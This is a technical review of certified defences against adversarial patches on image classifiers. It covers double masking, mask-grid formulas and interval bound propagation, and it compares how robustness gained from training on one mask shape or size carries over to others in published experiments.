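# How certified robustness to adversarial patches transfers across mask shapes, grids and sizes

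## Patch certificates and what it means for them to transfer

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker may set to any value, usually to make an image classifier return the wrong label. The attacker changes no pixels outside the patch. Because the altered pixels sit together, the attack also works in the physical world, where an attacker can print the patch and stick it on or beside an object that a camera will capture. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017, and other researchers have since used it against object detectors and systems that label images pixel by pixel (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021, *PatchCleanser*).

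One family of defences against adversarial patches provides a proof of robustness. The defender masks parts of the image, a piece at a time, and checks the classifier's label for what remains. If the label is right every time, no patch within stated limits can change the final answer. Few classifiers do well on this check without training for it, so developers train them on masked images. The training masks often differ from those used in the check. Transfer is how much of the benefit of training remains when the check uses masks of another shape, size or arrangement, or a different masking procedure. The known experiments that directly test combinations of training and certification masks date from 2020 to 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly focused on new kinds of image and new ways of certifying.

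### The attacker and the guarantee

A patch threat model is the set of patch shapes, sizes, numbers and positions the attacker may use. Let r be an array of zeros and ones the same size as the image, with zeros where the patch lies, and let R be the set of all allowed r. The attacker can turn a clean image x into any image of the form r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′, with r in R, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ is arbitrary. Most work takes R to be one square that may sit anywhere in the image. The defender has a conservative estimate of the square's size but does not know its position. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and all details of the defence.

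*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) sorts defences into empirical and certifiable ones. An empirical defence relies on an observation about how patches behave, and its developers test it by attacking it. Two early ones, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing, failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Even for a good defence, the result of such a test depends on the strength of the attack. Xiang and colleagues attacked a classifier protected by their own defence on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 77.2% after 100 steps of optimisation at one random patch location, and 69.9% with 200 steps and ten locations. These tests don't establish how far a stronger attack could lower it.

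The certified robust accuracy of a defence is the share of test images for which its certification procedure proves that the predicted label stays correct under every patch the threat model allows. In the same experiment it was 63.6%. No attack within the threat model can push accuracy below that figure, so papers on certified defences often include no attack experiments.

The certification procedure needs the true label, so it runs on labelled test images. The resulting percentage estimates how the defence would fare in use, but it does not certify individual images as they arrive from a camera. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that running the same check with the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label cannot work on the images that matter most, those that were certifiable when clean but whose raw prediction a patch has changed. For such an image, some mask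 hides the patch and restores the old label, so the masked predictions cannot all match the new one and the check fails. The defence still returns the right label, but the user has no certificate for it.

### Double masking

Most of this literature centres on PatchCleanser's double-masking defence. A mask is a region of the image that the defence blanks out before classification. A mask set is the collection of masks, normally k² overlapping squares in a k×k grid.

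In the first round, the defence applies each mask separately and records the classifier's label for each masked copy. Most masked copies of a clean dog picture still show much of the dog. If all the labels agree, the defence returns that label and stops.

A patch makes the predictions on the masked copies disagree. At least one copy has the whole patch masked out and should get the true label, while the others still contain some or all of it. A majority vote would be a poor way to choose the label because the attacker can influence most of the copies. With a 39×39 patch on a 224×224 image and a 6×6 grid built by the formulas below, exactly one of the 36 masks hides the entire patch, and the attacker has some influence over the other 35 copies.

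The defence therefore runs a second round on each mask whose label differs from the majority label. It keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in the set, one at a time. If all these two-masked copies get the same label as the one-masked copy, the defence returns that label. When the first mask has removed the patch, only clean pixels remain, and hiding a few more should not change the label. When the first mask has missed the patch, one of the added masks will remove it and the label will probably change, in which case the defence discards that candidate and moves to the next. If no candidate passes, the defence returns the majority label from the first round.

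That gives three exits: unanimity, a dissenting label that holds up, and the majority by default.

### Why the label is right

The proof requires a covering mask set and two-mask correctness. A mask set is covering (called R-covering in the papers) when every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one mask. A classifier F has two-mask correctness on an image x with true label y when F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁ in the set. Since m₀ and m₁ may be the same mask, F must also be correct under every single mask.

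Xiang and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, double masking returns y for every patched version x′ of x. For any such x′, some mask m* hides the whole patch because the mask set is covering, so x′ ⊙ m* is identical to x ⊙ m*. We can then check each point at which the algorithm returns a label.

- Unanimity. One of the agreeing labels is the one under m*, and that label is y. All of them are therefore y.
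- A dissenting label that holds up. Say the label came from mask m′. Among the second masks was m*, and the copy under m′ and m* together contains no patch pixels, so its label is y. Since all the two-masked labels equal the dissenting label, the dissenting label is y.
- The majority by default. Suppose the majority label were wrong. Then m*, which gives y, would be one of the dissenters. All its two-masked copies are free of the patch and get the label y, so the defence would already have returned y in the second round and could not have reached this exit.

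To certify an image without generating any patches, the certifier therefore only has to check that the masks cover the threat model and that the classifier correctly labels every two-masked copy of the clean image.

Two-mask correctness is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. An image that fails on a single pair of masks may still withstand every real patch, but certified robust accuracy counts it as a failure. The condition also works for another inference rule, which Xiang and colleagues call challenger masking. This rule compares two masks that give different labels and keeps the one whose label matches the prediction with both masks applied. Under two-mask correctness, m* is always kept, so double masking and challenger masking certify exactly the same images. Challenger masking needs fewer predictions in the worst case but is slightly less accurate on clean images.

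### Building the grid

Along one axis of an image n pixels wide, a patch of side p can start at n − p + 1 different places. A mask of side m hides the patch completely from m − p + 1 of them. If k masks are to share the work, each taking over where its neighbour leaves off, then each has to handle

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

starting places. This s is the stride, the distance from one mask to the next, and the mask side follows from it:

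m = p + s − 1.

The last mask sits flush with the image's edge. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, reach the same result by tracking the patch's centre. A mask running from x to x + M hides a patch of radius r exactly when the centre lies between x + r and x + M − r. Masks have to overlap because these intervals, which are shorter than the masks, must together cover the image.

A 39×39 patch covers about 3% of a 224×224 image and can start at 186 positions along each axis. With six masks per axis, each mask accounts for 31 of those positions, so it must be 39 + 31 − 1 = 69 pixels wide to cover the patch at any of them. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu et al., 2023) uses this 6×6 grid and the 3×3 one.

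| Masks per axis (k) | Stride (s) | Mask side (m) | Image area under one mask | Masks in the set | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 100 | 19.9% | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 47 | 85 | 14.4% | 16 | 136 |
| 5 | 38 | 76 | 11.5% | 25 | 325 |
| 6 | 31 | 69 | 9.5% | 36 | 666 |

The last column gives the number of predictions that certification requires. N masks form N² ordered pairs (81 for the 3×3 grid and 1,296 for the 6×6 grid), but the order of the masks doesn't change the masked image. Certification therefore requires only N(N + 1)/2 predictions, including one for each mask paired with itself.

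A finer grid takes more computation and hides less of the picture. Two masks from the 3×3 grid can cover 40% of it, while two from the 6×6 grid cover at most 19%. Four of the 6×6 grid's 69-pixel masks together exactly fill each 100-pixel mask of the 3×3 grid. All four grids in the table defend against the same 39×39 patch, so the attacker is the same and any difference in certified accuracy comes from the classifier's task.

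### Which patches a certificate reaches

Whether a certificate transfers to another patch can mean two things, one of which is purely geometric. Given two-mask correctness, the guarantee covers every patch that lies fully inside at least one mask, and no others. A patch that is not fully inside any mask may still fail to fool the classifier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A patch's shape and pixel count matter only because they affect whether it meets this condition. The certificate from any of the grids above covers any patch that fits in a 39×39 box, such as a disc 39 pixels across, a 10×39 strip or a scatter of dots. It does not cover a 5×224 strip, which has fewer pixels than the square (1,120 against 1,521) but is too long for any mask to contain.

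Masks protect against a given patch size only if a patch of that size fits inside one mask wherever it is placed, so 69-pixel masks don't necessarily protect against 50-pixel patches. On the 6×6 grid, a 50×50 patch falls wholly inside a mask at 120 of its 175 starting places along each axis, or 47% of all positions in the image. An attacker can choose one of the other positions. At a few positions, even a line one pixel wide and 40 pixels long doesn't fit inside any single mask. For a grid with mask side m and stride s, the largest square that fits inside a mask at every position has side m − s + 1. This is 39 pixels in every row of the table, even for the 100-pixel masks.

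The guarantee holds if the defender overestimates the patch size, but not if they underestimate it. A defender who expects a patch of 50 pixels and faces one of 39 keeps the guarantee, but uses larger masks and certifies fewer images. *CertMask* also assumes a known patch size, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the usual need to know the patch's shape and size as an impractical feature of masking defences.

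The remedy is to choose masks that cover the wider threat model. The proof does not require square masks, so the set can mix shapes. For two patches at once, each "mask" can be a pair of squares, and certification then has to try up to four squares together. Each addition to the set increases the number of masked copies that the classifier must label correctly.

This argument does not depend on how the classifier was trained. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, where they retrain the classifier on masked images and keep the guarantee by leaving inference and certification unchanged. Training affects how many images pass the check, but not which patches a passed check rules out.

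### The image sets and the networks

Five collections of labelled images recur in the experiments.

- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images.
- ImageNette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images.
- CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
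- CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes of 600 images each.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds some 600,000 images, also 32×32, of single digits from house number plates.

Xiang et al. and Saha et al. enlarge the small images to 224×224, so the grids above also apply to these images. Both groups test square patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the image on ImageNet and ImageNette, and 0.4% or 2.4% on CIFAR-10. The 2.4% patch is 5×5 pixels at CIFAR-10's original resolution.

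Most of the networks are convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks such as ResNet slide small filters over the image and combine the local details they detect. Vision transformers cut the image into blocks and relate every block to every other. Xiang and colleagues found that their vision transformer certified more images than their ResNet even without training on masks, and they attributed this to the transformer's inherent tolerance of missing pixels.

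### Whether training carries over

In the other, empirical sense, transfer means that a model trained on one mask set passes certification with another. No theorem guarantees this, even from the 3×3 grid to the 6×6 grid, where every 69-pixel mask lies inside some 100-pixel mask of the 3×3 grid. A network may classify an image correctly under the larger mask and misclassify it under the smaller one, which reveals more of the image, and one error among 666 predictions is enough to lose the certificate.

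Matched training uses the same masks as certification, and mismatched training uses different ones. The two main methods here are Random Cutout, which trains on images with square masks at random positions, and Greedy Cutout, which trains on the masks that most raise the classifier's loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer), found one mask at a time. PatchCleanser used Random Cutout with squares of a single size, whatever grid it certified with, so mismatched training has been the norm from the start.

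Training with any mask teaches a network to recognise an object from part of it, and that skill ought to carry over to other masks. But Saha and colleagues point out that masks also add long artificial edges to the image, and that the position of those edges affects the prediction. A network may learn to ignore the kinds of edges in its training masks and still make errors on others. For example, Random Cutout's squares can extend past the image border, which the certification masks never do.

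A raw accuracy cannot settle which effect wins, because it mixes the cost of the mismatch with the difficulty of the new masks. A better measure is the share of the gain kept:

(mismatched accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (matched accuracy − baseline accuracy).

All three are certified robust accuracies computed with the same certification masks against the same threat model, and only the training differs. The ratio is 1 if mismatched training does as well as matched training, and 0 if it does only as well as the baseline. It is negative if mismatched training does worse than the baseline, and exceeds 1 if it beats matched training.

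In Saha and colleagues' results for a ResNet on SVHN, certified with the 6×6 grid, the network reaches 55.5% after Random Cutout, 69.5% after Greedy Cutout on the 6×6 masks and 64.1% after Greedy Cutout on the 3×3 masks. Training on the mismatched 3×3 masks therefore gives 8.6 of the 14.0 points gained with the matched masks, or 61%. This share should be reported with its baseline, because it rises to 72% when measured from a network trained on random picks from the 6×6 grid, which reaches 50.4%. Where the matched gain is only about a point, as on ImageNette, a few tenths of a point can change the ratio substantially, so it is not very reliable.

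For the same network, raw accuracies make transfer look worse than it is. Trained on the 6×6 masks, it certifies 69.5% of images with the 6×6 grid and 52.7% with the 3×3 grid. Training with Greedy Cutout on the 3×3 masks gets only 53.4% with the 3×3 grid, so the mismatch lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and nearly all of the drop came from the larger masks. Random Cutout gets 43.4% with the 3×3 grid, so the network kept 93% of Greedy Cutout's gain over it.

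A harder threat model has a stronger version of the same effect. If the patch grows from 39 to 64 pixels a side and the grid stays at 6×6, the formulas enlarge the masks from 69 to 90 pixels a side, so each hides 16% of the image. A pair of masks can then hide some objects completely, and no training can recover them. Jacob and colleagues varied the patch size for networks with no mask training, on photographs that each contained several objects, and the certified score fell nearly to zero once the patch covered 32% of the image. A mismatch between training and certification masks can't explain that drop, because there were no training masks. So a drop in accuracy when the patch grows or changes shape is evidence of poor transfer only if the accuracy of a network with matched training falls less against the same patch.

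## Interval bounds: training on squares and certifying other shapes

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) introduced the first certified patch defence in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. They trained networks against square patches, then certified the same networks against rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms. They called the transfer across shapes "surprisingly good", and their results support this for compact shapes, but not for lines on one of their two image datasets.

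The defence keeps the patch's pixels in the image instead of masking them, treats their values as unknown, and calculates how far those values could change the classifier's scores. This technique, interval bound propagation, comes from work on attackers who may change every pixel, but only by a small amount ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues worked out how to train large networks with it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

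### From pixels to a worst margin

Suppose first that the patch's position is known. A pixel inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, so it gets the interval [0, 1]. A pixel outside gets an interval of zero width at its actual value. The certifier passes these intervals through the network and calculates, for each unit in each layer, a range that must contain every value the unit could take.

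For a layer that computes Wz + b, the certifier describes each incoming interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The outgoing centre and radius are

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Convolutions follow the same formulas because they are also linear. Between these layers sits an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, the certifier simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

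The last layer gives a range of scores for each class. For true label y and any other class c, the worst margin is

m_c = (lowest score of y) − (highest score of c).

If this is positive for every c, no patch at that position can change the label. The certifier repeats the calculation for every position and keeps the smallest margin for each class, so a single position with a non-positive margin prevents certification. A 5×5 patch has 28² = 784 possible positions in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image.

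In a small example, an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.7, and an attacker controls one of them. The network has two hidden units, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The true class scores a + 0.1 and the only other class scores b. On the clean image, the true class scores 1.2 and the other class scores 0.3.

| Step | Patch on pixel 1 | Patch on pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres of the two pixels | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.5 |
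| Radii of the two pixels | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
| x₂ − x₁ | 0.2 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |
| a, after ReLU | [0.7, 1.7] | [0.4, 1.4] |
| b, after ReLU | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.6] |
| Lowest score of the true class | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Highest score of the other class | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Worst margin | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The smaller margin is negative, so the image gets no certificate, even though no one-pixel patch can fool this network. With the patch on pixel 2, a is lowest when x₂ = 0 and b is highest when x₂ = 1. The interval calculation combines these extremes, although they can't occur together. The true worst margin at that position is 0.5.

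Such errors build up from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that a network can adapt during training until the bounds are tight. Training for this defence therefore makes the classifier robust to patches and also adjusts its weights so that interval bounds can prove that robustness. Either benefit could fail to carry over to a new shape.

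### Training on all positions or a few

Certificate training replaces the class scores in the usual cross-entropy loss with the negated worst margins. The true class has a margin of 0 against itself, so the loss falls as its margins over the other classes grow.

Chiang and colleagues took two refinements from Gowal and colleagues. The first is to subtract the last layer's weights for one class from those for the other before calculating the bound, so that some of the uncertainty in a hidden unit cancels when both class scores depend on it. The second is to begin training with intervals of zero width and widen them gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

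Running every patch position through the network at every training step is expensive, so they compared three methods.

- All-patch training calculates the worst margin over every position.
- Random-patch training uses a few positions picked at random.
- Guided-patch training uses a second network, a U-net, to predict the margin at each position for each class. It then picks one position per class at random, using probabilities based on those predictions. The U-net learns from the margins that the classifier actually produces at the chosen positions.

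The guided method works because only a few positions matter for any one image, since there can't be more worst positions than classes. Chiang and colleagues checked every position at certification whichever training method they used, so using less compute for training does not weaken the guarantee.

Training on a sample of patch positions lowers certified robust accuracy. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, all-patch training averaged 22.0% over three small networks and took 45.8 GPU-hours. Ten random positions gave 18.6% in 0.8 hours, and ten guided ones gave 18.8% in 3.7 hours. The shorter training time made it practical to train a larger network, with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. All-patch training would have taken almost 15 days on this network, which reached 30.3% with 20 random positions. It reached 29.6% with 20 guided positions, although Chiang and colleagues report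 that guided training consistently beats random training.

### The shape test

Chiang and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They recalculated the certificate for other shapes, using networks trained on squares of 4, 16 or 25 pixels. This only requires changing which pixels start with the interval [0, 1].

The table lists the certified robust accuracy against each shape. A different shape with as many pixels as the square can't fit inside the square, so none of these results follows from extending the square's certificate geometrically.

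| Image set | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 91.6% | – | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST | 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 50.8% | – | 46.1% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

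Diamonds and parallelograms lose at most 6.1 points across their twelve results, and parallelograms beat the square in three of them. Lines do much worse on MNIST, losing 22.7 points at 16 pixels and 27.3 at 25, where nearly half of the certified images lose their certificates.

Chiang and colleagues say the losses are at most 5 points "in most cases" on MNIST and at most 6 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST limit holds in 6 of 11 cases. On CIFAR-10, the 16-pixel rectangle exceeds the limit, with a loss of 7.9 points.

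The rectangle column is hard to interpret. Chiang and colleagues tried several combinations of width and length, some with slightly more pixels than the training square, and reported only the lowest accuracy. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the patch's larger size rather than its shape. The column also doesn't describe an attacker who can choose among all those rectangles, because an image would then need a certificate for every one of them. Xiang and colleagues later certified against all rectangles of up to 1% of the image at once, using masks of six shapes.

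Chiang and colleagues suggest that the losses for lines come from their small overlap with the training squares. A straight line one pixel wide can share 2 of its 4 pixels with a 2×2 square, but only 4 of 16 with a 4×4 square and 5 of 25 with a 5×5 one. On MNIST, the losses grow as this fraction shrinks. But on CIFAR-10 they are 4.7, 4.8 and 1.3 points, so the line with the smallest shared fraction has the smallest loss.

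The networks also seem to have differed between the two image sets. The MNIST accuracies on square patches match those the paper reports elsewhere for a four-layer network with all-patch training, while the CIFAR-10 ones match the larger five-layer network trained with 20 random patch positions. The contrast between the two sets could therefore come from the images, the network or the training method.

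### What a matched network would have shown

The experiment has no network both trained and certified on lines, so we can't calculate what share of the training gain carries over from squares to lines. The 27.3-point loss on MNIST might come entirely from lines being harder to certify than squares. The small loss on CIFAR-10 might understate the effect of training on squares, since a network trained on lines might have done much better than 29.0%.

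Chiang and colleagues also did not report attacks with the new shapes. They did report attacks with 5×5 squares, and on MNIST the networks averaged 66.1% accuracy under attack and 62.0% certified accuracy, so the bounds were fairly tight. The gap might be much wider for lines. A network could resist most real line-shaped patches and still fail certification because its weights keep the intervals narrow only when the unknown pixels form a square.

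Some evidence suggests that long patches are harder to certify against, however the model is trained. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduces BagCert, a classifier that scores small neighbourhoods of the image separately and adds up the scores. Its certificate assumes that the attacker controls every score whose neighbourhood touches the patch. With 7×7 neighbourhoods, a 4×6 patch affects up to 120 scores and a 1×24 patch up to 210, although both have 24 pixels. Certifying against the 1×24 patch therefore requires a much larger winning margin.

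Their training loss covers a range of affected areas without specifying a patch shape. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network certified 60% of images against 5×5 squares and, with no retraining, at least 40% against 24-pixel rectangles of any proportions. It outperformed the interval-bound networks on both kinds of patch. This experiment also lacks a control network trained on the specific shape being tested, so we can't tell how much of the remaining drop training could recover.

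Chiang and colleagues also tried a threat model in which the attacker may change any k pixels, adjacent or not. For each unit in the first layer, the certifier adds the k largest absolute weights to the clean value to get the upper bound and subtracts them to get the lower bound. Bounds for later layers follow the usual formulas. The resulting certificate covers every shape of up to k pixels and needs only one pass through the network, because the bound does not depend on position.

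For very small patches, certifying against any set of pixels instead of just squares can lower certified accuracy only slightly. On MNIST, a fully connected network was certified on 90.8% of images against any four pixels, compared with 91.5% for one trained and certified on 2×2 squares. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 31.2% and 35.5%. The convolutional networks did worse than the fully connected ones, and the tests covered at most ten pixels.

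At ten pixels the MNIST network still certified 86.8%, a result that covers every ten-pixel line. The square-trained network certified only 46.7% on 16-pixel lines. Because the line lengths and the networks both differ, this is only weak evidence that training on squares caused at least part of the loss.

### Why interval bounds stayed on small images

Chiang and colleagues wrote that their defence was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet". One obstacle is the number of positions a patch can occupy, which is 34,596 for a 39×39 patch in a 224×224 image. Gowal and colleagues estimate that each interval calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. Double masking with the 6×6 grid needs only 666 predictions in total. Random-patch training avoids most of this computation during training, but certification still has to check every position.

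The other obstacle is accuracy on clean images. After certificate training against 5×5 patches, the larger CIFAR-10 network classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly, although its architecture can reach about 89%. Levine and Feizi (2020) soon used a different method, described in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, to reach 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy against the same patch size. They also certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42×42 patches. On MNIST, interval bounds still gave higher certified accuracy against 5×5 patches, at 60.4% compared with 52.4%.

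Later improvements to interval training address attacks that change every pixel slightly, rather than patch attacks. Gowal and colleagues had already trained on ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 and certified about 6% of them at ε = 1/255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) reports markedly better results on images of that size. Interval bounds are still at the core of all recent leading certified training methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

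The scale of experiments has changed little. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared the main methods after tuning each one thoroughly. Their main experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64×64. They found that, since interval training began, results have clearly improved at small ε but only marginally at larger ε. They caution that their findings may not hold for other threat models.

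It is unclear which of these trends would apply to patches. Over one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the interval widths for a 5×5 patch add up to 25. They add up to about 16 for ε = 2/255, where the newer methods help, and about 64 for ε = 8/255, where they hardly help. A patch also concentrates that width in a few pixels. No known study has applied the newer training methods to patches or repeated the shape test with them.

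## PatchCleanser: square cutouts in training, other sizes and shapes in certification

Interval-bound training adjusts a network's weights to keep the bounds tight, so it ties the network to one kind of proof. PatchCleanser's certificate, by contrast, depends only on the labels a classifier gives to masked copies of an image, so it works with any classifier, and training on masked images is optional. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks with large square masks and certified them against small squares, large squares, long strips and pairs of patches. They were not studying transfer, but these experiments from 2021 and 2022 all test mismatched training.

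### The training recipe

Random Cutout blanks out two 128×128 squares in each 224×224 training image, whatever patch the network is later tested against. In the code the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group released with the paper, each square is centred on a pixel chosen uniformly at random, and any part outside the image is cut off. A square centred on a corner hides only 64×64 pixels, and fewer than one square in five fits entirely inside the image. Allowing for overlap, the two squares hide about 42% of the image on average.

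The networks started with weights learned on ImageNet. For the other image sets, Xiang and colleagues trained them for ten more epochs (passes through the training images), once with Cutout and once without.

The masks used in certification are usually much smaller than the training squares. Against a 32×32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, the default 6×6 grid uses 64×64 masks, each a quarter the area of a full training square. Two of them hide at most 16% of the image. But certification requires the right label under all 666 pairs of masks from the grid, while a training step uses only one random pair of squares per image.

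The training and certification masks differ only in size, shape and position. They have the same flat colour because both the training code and the certification code set hidden pixels to zero after normalising the image (shifting and scaling its pixel values).

### What Cutout adds

Xiang and colleagues compared a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResMLP, each trained with and without Cutout. Like a ViT, ResMLP cuts the image into blocks, but it mixes them with ordinary fully connected layers. They also added a sixth image set, Flowers-102, made up of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives certified robust accuracy without Cutout, then with it.

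| Image set | Patch area | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
| ImageNette | 2% | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 2% | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
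| SVHN | 2.4% | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

Cutout raised certified accuracy in all 18 comparisons, by 0.7 to 64.4 points, so training on large random squares helps with small squares at fixed positions. Clean accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points. The ResNet on SVHN gained the most. Without Cutout, that network labelled 96.6% of clean digits correctly with the defence in place, but almost none of the images passed certification.

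The ViT gained less from Cutout than the ResNet on every image set, but it certified more images both with and without Cutout. On ImageNet and Flowers-102, the ViT without Cutout certified more images than the ResNet with it, so the choice of network mattered more there than the training masks.

Cutout did little for the ViT and ResMLP on ImageNet, which Xiang and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of training on that dataset. Cutout's effect is also harder to isolate there, because the networks without it use publicly released weights, while those with it seem to have had further training as well as the masks.

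These results give only the gain from mismatched training, which is the numerator of the share of the gain kept. The ResNet's 11.4-point gain on ImageNet could therefore be nearly everything that mask training can offer, or only half of it. Finding the denominator requires training a network on the certification masks themselves, which Saha and colleagues did in 2023.

### Larger patches

The grid formulas produce larger masks for larger patches. The next table shows results for the ViT trained with Cutout on ImageNet, always with a 6×6 grid. The first three accuracies come from all 50,000 validation images and the last two from a random 5,000.

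| Patch side | Patch area | Mask side | Most that two masks can hide | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1% | 56 | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

The network's accuracy falls steadily as the certification masks approach the size of the 128-pixel training squares. If the difference in mask size were the main problem, accuracy should be highest near that size. The simpler explanation is that the masks leave too little of the picture to recognise.

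Another experiment by Xiang and colleagues supports this with the attacker held fixed. They certified the same ViT against a 32×32 patch, using grids from 2×2 to 6×6. By the formulas, the 2×2 grid needs 128×128-pixel masks, exactly the size of the uncut training squares. It certified 44.3% of images, 18 points below the 62.2% for the 6×6 grid with its 64-pixel masks, even though the ViT had to classify images correctly under only 10 distinct mask pairs instead of 666.

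Certified accuracy depends on the number of mask combinations as well as on mask size. The 2×2 grid's masks are only two pixels narrower than those the 6×6 grid uses against a 112×112 patch, and two masks can hide nearly two-thirds of the image in either case. Yet certified accuracy is 44.3% with the 2×2 grid and 20.5% with the 6×6 grid. The finer grid places its masks in many more combinations, and an image can't be certified if the model misclassifies it under even one of them.

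Using ImageNet's hand-drawn boxes around objects, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy generally rises with object size, since a mask can hide a small object completely. Accuracy also varies widely between classes. The ViT certified every test image of hamsters and of rapeseed, but only 4% of the images in each of the Appenzeller dog and screen classes.

In a later paper, Jacob and colleagues also attributed the decline in their own scores to the larger masks. Another later paper, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, gives a similar explanation for a rival masking defence whose certified accuracy reached zero at a patch side of 96 pixels.

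Mismatched training may still cause some of the loss. Xiang and colleagues did not train a network on the masks for each patch size, and they reported results for networks trained without Cutout at only one patch size per image set. A network trained on 130-pixel masks at the 36 grid positions might certify more than 20.5% of images. But the mismatch could explain most of the fall from 66.4% only if it did more harm as the training and certification masks became closer in size.

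An attack may still fail on an image that has lost its certificate. In its notes on the code, the research group suggests attacking an uncertified image by finding a pair of masks that gives a wrong label, putting the patch there, and optimising it until most of the one-masked copies also get a wrong label. The group writes that this "shouldn't be too hard", but gives no results in the notes.

### Guessing the patch size wrong

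A defender has to choose the masks before seeing the patch, so the grid depends on an estimate of the patch's size. Xiang and colleagues tested overestimates by building masks for larger and larger patches while the real patch stayed at 32×32 pixels. Clean accuracy barely changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually.

PatchCleanser describes the effect of overestimating the patch size as small. Certification depends only on the mask set, so masks for a 64×64 patch certify 46.1% of images whether the real patch is that large or smaller. Masks matched to the true patch size certify 62.1%, so overestimating the area by a factor of four loses 16 points, or about a quarter of the certified images. The lower figure is still well above the 26.0% that the best earlier defence certified against a 2% patch.

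Clean accuracy is a poor measure of this loss. It stays above 80% with masks for a 112×112 patch and falls to the level of random guessing only at 192×192. PatchCleanser can label a clean image correctly without two-mask correctness, as long as most of the predictions on one-masked copies are correct and no wrong dissenting label survives the second round. A defender who checked only clean accuracy could therefore badly over-estimate the patch size without noticing.

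Underestimating the patch size is much worse. Suppose the defender builds the 6×6 grid for a 32-pixel patch and the attacker's patch is 33 pixels wide. Along each axis, the patch can start at 192 places, and at four of them no mask covers it completely. About 4% of positions in the image are therefore uncovered, and the attacker can pick any of them.

At such a position, all 36 one-masked copies contain some of the attacker's pixels. If the attacker can get the same wrong label on all of them, the defence returns that label in the first round without starting the second. The certification algorithm checks whether the masks cover the threat model before it checks any predictions. Here they don't, so it rejects every image, and certified accuracy against the 33-pixel patch is zero.

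If the defender learns in time that the patch is larger than expected, they can run the same trained network with larger masks. The accuracies for larger patches show the accuracy they would get without retraining.

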